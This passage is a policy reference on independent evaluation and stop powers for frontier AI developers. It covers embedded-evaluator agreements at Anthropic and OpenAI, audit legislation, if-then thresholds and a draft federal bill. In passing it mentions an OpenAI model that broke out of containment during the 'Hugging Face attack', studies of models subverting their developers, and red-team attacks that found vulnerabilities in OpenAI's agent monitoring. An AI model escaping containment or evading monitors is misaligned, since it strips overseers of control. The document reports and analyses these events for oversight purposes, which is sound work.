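1. Independence. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Frontier developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant commercial business with them, and never make payment depend on what they find.

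2. Different viewpoints. Each company embeds several organisations with relevant expertise across the main areas of risk, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

3. Transparency. Evaluators disclose their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms they worked under. Companies limit non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators speak promptly and without filtering to the board. They may redact published findings only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

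4. Protection from retaliation. A company does not punish evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. This covers retaliatory lawsuits and requires funding that evaluators can count on even after a bad report.

5. Access. Evaluators get what the company's own senior risk assessors get, including the same systems, data, tools and offices, and candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Customers' and other third parties' sensitive data is exempt.

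The signatories want conditions like these standardised and enforced. They also describe embedded evaluation as a complement to public transparency and wider access for other researchers, so a company that offers it in place of those gives less than they asked for.

On the same day, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards and look for unintended aims. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture was already a business partner of Anthropic and earns money by helping clients deploy AI. The choice is very hard to reconcile with the first of the five conditions, though the letter appeared too late for Anthropic to consider it.

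According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that Anthropic planned to add other evaluators and that Accenture would work with other developers. A large consultancy can hire more people than a small nonprofit can. But Anthropic said it was still working out how evaluators would operate, so the public learned who would do the work and how much it might cost before learning what the evaluators could see or publish.

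### The October dispute over publication

The negotiations that followed were mostly about who would control the reports. As recently as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks cited in a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

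Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One source said that by October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

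The companies have trade secrets to protect and don't want their training methods in a public report, but details of how a model was trained are often also evidence about how dangerous it is. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator that wants to be invited back can feel pressure to please the company even if the company makes no threats.

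Something like this had already happened. In August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They had planned two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report.

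The look-alike rule from the start of this reference shows how much publication rights matter. With the same numbers as before, honest compliance costs a developer 10 units, a look-alike safeguard costs 2, and exposure adds a penalty of 12. Suppose an embedded evaluator notices a look-alike 90% of the time and can always publish. Faking then has an expected cost of 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, so the company complies. If the company can block publication of half of those findings, the evaluator still notices 90% of look-alikes, but the chance of exposure falls to 45% and the expected cost of faking falls to 7.4, so the company fakes.

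### What METR and SecureBio got

On October 14, METR proposed terms of its own, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

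Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the parties set the categories of redaction in advance and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share it when an assessment really needs it. The METR team is kept separate from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

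SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators in this tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. The top tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards.

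The tiers let new evaluators advance, but they also mean that "Anthropic has embedded evaluators" describes very different arrangements. An evaluator that cannot publish without permission fails the first of the five conditions. Campaigners comparing another company with Anthropic should ask which tier that company has matched.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access" to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Each organisation has its own task and terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz set out in a commentary.

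Apollo has the most detailed agreement. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out this behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but it may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

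Apollo may talk only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if other employees approach Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This arrangement offers little help to an employee who wants to report a problem quietly, especially so soon after OpenAI fired three safety researchers.

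METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this work is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

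Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap given where the Hugging Face attack began. Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight more weeks of work, with broader access, in early 2027. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he seems right. The work may make models safer without telling the public much about OpenAI.

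The table compares the September pledges with the most detailed agreement at each company, using the terms reported by CNA, Clubic, Mowshowitz and UA.News.

| | Pledged in September | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Code, data, training results and checkpoints for agreed claims, models and periods |
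| Duration | Continuing | Under way by mid-October 2026 | Four months |
| Choice of staff to speak to | Direct contact with employees | Staff encouraged to share information as with a colleague | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names |
| Redaction | Companies may protect sensitive information | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can dispute cuts publicly | Confidential information, including supporting evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
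| Publication | No editorial control by the company | No veto over findings on risks, incidents or practices | Two reports; statements by staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

### Weaker substitute or usable pilot

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI had walked back its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, recalled watching auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already committed to continued, employee-like access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also approve each member of the assessors' teams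 in many cases.

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is probably the most important gap. He considers such checks the main job of an embedded evaluator. The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI had followed them, and embedded evaluators who study only the models could not settle another dispute like it.

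OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and the company has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Mowshowitz himself was glad that OpenAI had the programme without being forced to, and that it involved credible partners and valuable questions. Nathan Calvin of Encode called METR's scope extremely narrow but considered the collaborations a reasonable first step.

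Evaluators' past work gives some support to this more hopeful view. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and wrote that "we do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". It objected, among other things, to Anthropic's use of a staff survey with problems in its sample size and framing. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR made public in October. Both projects were narrow, and both produced criticism that the companies could not have welcomed. They are weaker evidence that a narrow project could expose a broken promise, because one assessed a written argument and the other a technical system.

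Findings like these can also make the next demand easier to win. Boise State Public Radio says that a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development prompted concern about recursive self-improvement, and that some people in the field now want new regulation of it.

Even the best of these agreements is small. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who said that six people could not audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established process. The Hugging Face investigation supports his worry. According to Mother Jones, the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of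 the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

Anthropic's terms with METR come close enough to the pledge to count as a real concession, although only a seriously embarrassing finding will show whether the publication rights hold. OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Presenting them as the finished programme would be relabeling, but OpenAI has not done so thus far. Campaigners can test whether OpenAI is making a real concession or relabeling by asking it to meet specific terms by the end of Apollo's four months, such as open contact with staff, access to internal messages and a mandate to check compliance with OpenAI's own framework. Anthropic has already given METR free contact with staff and the right to publish on company practices, so OpenAI would find it hard to call either impossible.

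### The White House Accord

In late September, between the pledges and the contracts, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Trump has called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The signatories did not specify how reviews should work, so each company picks its own evaluators, negotiates the scope with them and decides what to do about a bad finding. A company may also pay its evaluators, as Anthropic pays Accenture.

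The Accord has already affected which promise OpenAI claims to be keeping. In November the company said that its four agreements supported its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz notes that it did not mention Altman's pledge. He finds the claim plausible, and the Accord is vague enough for many arrangements to satisfy it. A developer that has made two promises on the same subject can point to the easier one. Campaigners who win a specific pledge should therefore keep quoting it and be wary of celebrating a vague agreement soon afterward.

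The Accord still has some value as a basis for legislation, because a legislator can present an audit law as a way to carry out what the companies have signed. It covers companies that had made no pledge of their own, and it puts a president who opposes most AI regulation on record in favour of outside review.

### Making audits a legal duty

Illinois has gone furthest. Its SB 315 will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. A developer can end a voluntary contract, or let one lapse after an unflattering report, but under SB 315 it will still need an auditor. Auditors could also find breaches that are hard to detect under California's SB 53.

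Annual audits fit AI development poorly, however. If conclusions can go out of date within weeks, an audit in January may be of little use in judging a model the company trains in June. Advocates who want to improve the law, or copy it elsewhere, should ask for additional reviews after major releases and serious incidents, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. They also have until 2028 to build up the supply of auditors. METR secured about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for many more evaluators, but it is much less than the $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend.

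California legislators have tried to regulate the auditors themselves. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could have used certification as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Under the bargaining rule, this is a reward for accepting oversight instead of a penalty for refusing it. The danger is that developers would look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers would compete for their business. AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of misconduct by them. Such a register would make bad auditors easier to identify, but would not by itself require developers to hire good ones.

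The federal FRONTIER Act bill and a proposed standards body for the industry would move the question to the national level, but neither currently binds anyone. Voluntary standards partly fill the gap for now. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters of AEF-1, a set of terms for evaluations that the September letter cites as an example of what to standardise.

Rule-makers will have to decide who chooses the auditor and who pays. If the developer does both, the auditor has a reason to go easy on it to keep the contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US companies. The new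 body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of the body's standards.

Evaluators' independence is easier to defend when developers don't pay them, but it can still be disputed. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Having a public body assign auditors from an accredited list and pay them from a levy on all developers would answer much of this criticism. It would also stop companies from rewarding friendly auditors with repeat business.

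The least developed part of this ladder is what happens after a bad finding. When METR judged that Anthropic's risk report did not support its conclusion, it could publish that judgment but could not make Anthropic change anything. Apollo and Transluce will be in the same position at OpenAI. Publication can still hurt a company through its staff, customers and the courts. An insurer or government buyer could also make a clean audit a condition of doing business, as Brundage and colleagues propose for public procurement. A modest next demand would be for legislators to require a company to answer each finding in writing and fix the problem by a set date, without giving anyone the power to block the model.

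## From self-set thresholds to a legal power to stop

An auditor who finds a dangerous model can publish the finding, but no US federal law is designed to let anyone stop the model. Campaigners seek that power through another ladder of demands. They first ask a developer to say at what level of capability it would stop, then ask which safeguards would let it continue, and finally seek a binding threshold that the developer cannot change alone and someone else can enforce. Most leading developers have met some version of the first demand. In 2026 Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause, OpenAI released a model that had crossed the company's highest threshold for hacking ability, and members of Congress had several rival proposals for a legal power to stop to choose from.

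### The four parts of an if-then commitment

The first demand usually takes the form of an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky described the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model gains a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and it delays release or development if they are not ready. A complete commitment has four parts, which a made-up example about biological weapons can illustrate:

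1. Capability. The model can guide someone with an undergraduate knowledge of biology through making a known dangerous virus.

2. Test. Before each release, the company compares how far novices get with the model and how far they get with only a search engine.

3. Required safeguard. The company has filters that block this help, and security that would keep a criminal group from stealing the model.

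4. Consequence. Until both safeguards work, the company does not release the model or train a more capable one.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, uses almost the same four parts in a draft statute. The draft defines a safety framework as a policy that sets capability thresholds, evaluation methods, staged mitigations and criteria for pausing training or deployment.

A company can weaken any of the commitment's four parts, and one weak part leaves campaigners with very little even if the other three are strong. The company can require a second condition besides the capability, as OpenAI said its framework did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. It can also run a test too easy to reveal what the model can do, promise only "appropriate" safeguards, or replace the pause with a promise to review the situation.

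Companies accept if-then commitments more readily than pauses because any loss comes later and may never come at all. Suppose a developer would lose 50 units by stopping, and it sees a one-in-ten chance that it will ever have to. The promise carries an expected loss of 5, so under the bargaining rule a campaign that can inflict 6 units of harm will win it. Once a model crosses the threshold, however, the developer loses the full 50 by keeping the promise. If it would still lose only 6 by breaking the promise, it will break it or rewrite it first. Campaigners therefore have to make withdrawal more damaging to the company before a model reaches the threshold.

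### The 2023 argument over Anthropic's policy

Anthropic made commitments of this kind in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens, and each higher level required stricter safeguards. Anthropic said the system would require it to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its ability to meet the requirements. It had not yet defined the fourth level but promised to do so before training a model at the third.

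Safety researchers disagreed about whether voluntary scaling policies were a step towards regulation or a replacement for it. Paul Christiano, whose research group had helped develop the idea, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary policies could not substitute for law, because some developers would not adopt them and nobody would oversee them properly. He supported them because he expected them to make good regulation more likely, and said he would have serious reservations if he thought they made it less likely. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, went further in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), arguing that a call to pause immediately often leaves open what would end the pause, whereas a scaling policy states what the company must achieve before it continues. He wanted companies to adopt such policies and governments to turn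 them into law.

Simeon Campos, founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, replied with *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). In established risk management, an organisation says how much risk it will accept and then shows that its risk is below that level. Anthropic had not said what probability of catastrophe it would accept, and Campos considered its thresholds too vague to serve as a substitute. He worried that the reassuring name would lead policymakers to settle for a voluntary policy when they might otherwise have regulated.

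Christiano and Hubinger have so far been mostly right that laws would follow. California, New York and Illinois all built on the documents that companies had published. But California's SB 53 holds a company only to its own framework, so if the company deletes its commitment to pause, the state can't enforce one. Legislators adopted the form of the scaling policy without its stopping condition, and Campos was right to worry about that narrower point.

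### When the thresholds came close

Anthropic rewrote the stopping condition in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, though the 2023 version allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor. Later versions before 3.0 said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

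Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the world may become less safe. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that its thresholds were harder to judge than it had expected, because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one.

The competitive argument is serious, but Anthropic also had rivals in 2023 and could have made it then. By 2026 the models were more capable and a pause would have cost far more, which is when, by the arithmetic above, we should expect a company to rewrite its promise. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. In November its chief executive still promised to stop under some conditions, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believed it was possible to build AI safely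 and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Amodei, 2026). He specified no capability, test or required safeguard.

Campaigners can still use Anthropic's reasoning. A company that says it would lose too much by stopping alone has given an argument for a threshold that binds all its competitors, and will find it awkward to oppose one.

OpenAI kept its threshold and judged its own compliance with it. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model with High cyber capability needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. On August 7, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that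 did not meet stronger controls. On September 1 it named Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing it to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

OpenAI applied the label even though it was inconvenient and accepted restrictions on a product it wanted to sell, so a self-set threshold can change what a company does. But the first release came less than four weeks after the warning, and OpenAI alone decided that its safeguards were good enough. This was probably consistent with its framework, which describes Critical as a level that requires more protection, not a permanent end to development. Anyone who asks a company when it would stop should also ask what would let it resume and who would decide.

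### A stop power without a threshold

The US government has already used powers designed for another purpose to block access to frontier models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export restrictions halted access to two Anthropic models on June 12, 2026. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

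In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written during that period, Ball called the arrangement in effect an involuntary licensing system. Nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence, and he thought that included the administration. He expected the administration to refuse every request for a general release until it had a standard. Developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. This gives them a commercial reason to want a written threshold, since without one an official may be able to refuse a release without explaining what would be approved.

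Ball would start with the companies' existing frameworks, have government-licensed private auditors check whether companies follow them, and let common standards develop from what the auditors learn. He argues that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, and that the leading companies are best placed to try. He was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, though he presented the proposal as his own.

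He also doubts that thresholds based on a model's characteristics will last. A capability that takes enormous computing power to train today will take much less in a year, and future models may change daily as they learn. He prefers to regulate the company as a whole. His objection is strong against thresholds based on computing power but weaker against thresholds based on capability, since a model that can help someone make a virus is just as dangerous if it took little computing power to train. But a capability threshold needs a reliable test, and for some risks none exists.

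### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic (2026) proposed its own route to a legal stop in June, in a document called the Advanced AI Framework. The process would work as follows:

1. Coverage. The rules apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the total computation used in training. It must also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion.

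2. Testing. The developer tests its models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three.

3. Disclosure. It publishes a safety framework, a report on each significant new model and, at least every six months, an assessment of the risk that remains after its safeguards. Each year it certifies that it has followed the framework.

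4. Outside review. Within six months of the law's enactment it engages an independent evaluator, who publishes a view on whether the company's risk assessment is sound.

5. Agency review. A government agency looks for any of four violations. Required documents may be missing, the evaluator may be unqualified or have a conflict of interest, or the evaluator may have had too little time or access. Finally, the company's assessment or the evaluator's may have found that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

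6. Remedies. The agency can seek fines, prohibit the company from deploying further covered models until it corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, require it to restrict a model already in use.

Steps 5 and 6 are options for policymakers, not firm recommendations, and Anthropic says policymakers could start with something lighter. Anthropic also lists ways to keep the agency from abusing its power. The agency might have to win a lawsuit before imposing any remedy, with temporary orders available when a catastrophe is imminent. Congress could also forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

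That last option would weaken the whole design. If the agency can act only on what the developer or its evaluator has found, a lenient evaluator can prevent a model from crossing the legal threshold. The framework acknowledges that companies may shop for lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random. This would help a great deal if Congress made it compulsory. Another weakness is that the remedies restrict only deployment, so a company could continue training a model that the agency had barred it from releasing.

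Anthropic said Congress should not preempt state laws, or override them with federal law, unless the federal regime met or exceeded the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, it said, Congress should preempt state laws only on functions it had expressly taken over, such as testing covered models, and complying with the federal law should not protect a company from liability under state law.

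### A gate with a deadline

OpenAI had published a weaker proposal on June 2, eight days before Anthropic's. It was a blueprint for a federal framework, not a bill. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined the proposal line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology. Before release, the most capable models would have to undergo an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

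Khan concludes that the evaluation requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to evaluate models. If CAISI can finish four evaluations within the deadline and developers submit seven models, three can go on sale without an evaluation. The requirement is therefore weakest when CAISI is busiest, and a developer could weaken it further by submitting several models together. A House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, but money alone might not fix this. Khan expects the main shortage to be experts, whom AI companies can pay much more than the government can.

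She credits the blueprint with avoiding a single government censor between a company and its customers. But it also removes the only binding way to stop a release. If CAISI warns against a release, the developer can go ahead as long as it publishes the warning and its response, and a lawsuit afterwards cannot undo a catastrophe. She suggests either matching CAISI's funding to its workload or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. The rule for missed deadlines also affects what companies lobby for, because developers have a reason to want a well-funded evaluator if the model has to wait, but may prefer an overworked one if it can ship.

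### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026, Politico reported, and Anthropic confirmed, that the company had given some congressional offices a draft bill based on its framework. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) summarises the most criticised provision, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Automated AI research, the fourth risk in the June framework, was not on the list.

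Only the Commerce Department could seek a stop order. According to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington, D.C. The case would have to explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and show that nothing less restrictive would prevent it. The judge would decide from scratch, without deferring to the department's expertise. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it. Keeping a dangerous model offline for a year would take the original order and eight renewals.

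The draft defined "imminent" as "present or impending", which suits a leaking chemical tank better than a training run whose dangers may appear months later. Wiblin found it unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would count.

The department would rely heavily on outside evaluators for evidence. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators on a government register would review each developer regularly and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

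The draft would also have barred states from requiring AI companies to publish their safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Wiblin says this would undo most of the flagship AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. States would have kept common-law liability and laws such as those on child protection and whistleblowers.

Another clause listed states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, whether by statute, court decree or other means. But the leaked text did not connect this clause to the part that displaces state law, so as written the states would have kept that power. Wiblin thinks the clause makes sense only if the drafters meant to remove the power. If they finished the text that way, California's whole government could believe that an unreleased model might kill everyone in the state and still have no legal means to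 stop it.

### Anthropic's defence

Both critics and supporters compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced that summer. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collected their reactions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information. But he found it weaker on emergency shutdowns, and it gave the government almost no power to write safety rules. It also did not require auditors to be licensed, so he expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

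Nathan Calvin of Encode was much harsher. He thought the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does, because it combined limits on state courts with a very demanding test for the federal government. He said the judge would have to consider how an order might harm the developer but would not be told to weigh considerations on the other side. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, argued that under Anthropic's own June condition the draft should not have preempted anything, because it was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than state law.

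Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered publicly, and Mowshowitz reproduced much of his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He took the damage figures from California law and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. On preemption, he said some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass a law unless it constrained regulation somewhere. He said Anthropic would revise the draft to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

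He argued that a court order is needed because a power to halt models is substantial and open to abuse, and he compared it to emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that under workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer and argue about it later. Mistakes with frontier AI may also be impossible to reverse. The comparison supports a faster procedure than the one Wiblin describes, and Anthropic's own framework had suggested temporary orders for emergencies.

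The draft was stronger than the framework because it would have let a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release, which Mowshowitz called a big improvement. The draft would also have required a developer to report a model that broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic has good reason to fear a broad federal power. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* notes that the Trump administration banned the company from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June. Wiblin accepts that hostile officials might use the power to extract political concessions while ignoring dangerous research. That risk is an argument for judicial oversight of the federal government, but it does not explain why states should lose their powers. Wiblin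 suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court. A judge would still guard against abuse, and an unwilling Commerce Secretary could no longer keep a case out of court.

He says Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but attributed the problem to communication. The revisions Anthropic has described would still not let a state halt a model's training or deployment.

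### How an early law can close off later demands

A weak federal law would do little harm to a ladder if legislators could strengthen it later and states could go further in the meantime. It would do more harm if it displaced state laws, because each state's AI safety law has so far made the next one easier to pass. If federal law preempted state rules on disclosure and audits, the next attempt could be made only in Congress, where opponents could stop it with a single win.

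It could also take away tools campaigners already have. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a court order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. They also want the court to block models capable of recursive self-improvement (using AI to build more capable AI) until OpenAI can ensure those models will be aligned with human values. The states may well lose. But if Congress completed the loose clause in Anthropic's draft, it could prevent state courts from granting such orders, in exchange for a federal power that officials might never manage to use.

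Khan points out that Congress can preempt state laws on the day a bill takes effect, whereas CAISI would need years to develop evaluation methods and certify assessors. If preemption came first, companies could spend those years without either state or federal rules. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying preemption until the federal system was working.

An expiry date would limit the damage. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes an earlier bill by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, which would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI systems. The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill's safety requirements would have expired at the same time. Three years is still a long time, because the leading models change every few months. Bullock (2026),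 in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption made it, as written, worse than nothing.

Cimino's argument about Congress is the best case for accepting some preemption. If enough members refuse to vote for a bill without it, the choice may be between a compromise and no federal power. This argument was more persuasive early in 2026 than at the end of the year. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for a bill. President Trump could still veto one, but a campaign that expects more influence in a few months should be reluctant to trade away state laws now.

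### What advocates would accept

On September 16, weeks before the draft became public, a coalition of 20 organisations gave Senate leaders three minimum terms for any federal framework. The signatories of its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), include Encode, Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The coalition wanted the government, not AI companies, to be able to set binding safety standards. It also wanted mandatory independent evaluation of models, both before companies use them internally and before release, and it wanted federal law to set a floor that states can exceed.

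Anthropic's draft meets perhaps one of these in part. It makes outside evaluation compulsory, although companies would pay their evaluators. It gives the government little scope to set standards, and it replaces state laws on the subjects it covers. But the letter contains no explicit request for a power to stop a model. Congress could satisfy the letter's demands with standards enforced only by fines, so advocates who want a binding threshold would need to ask for one explicitly.

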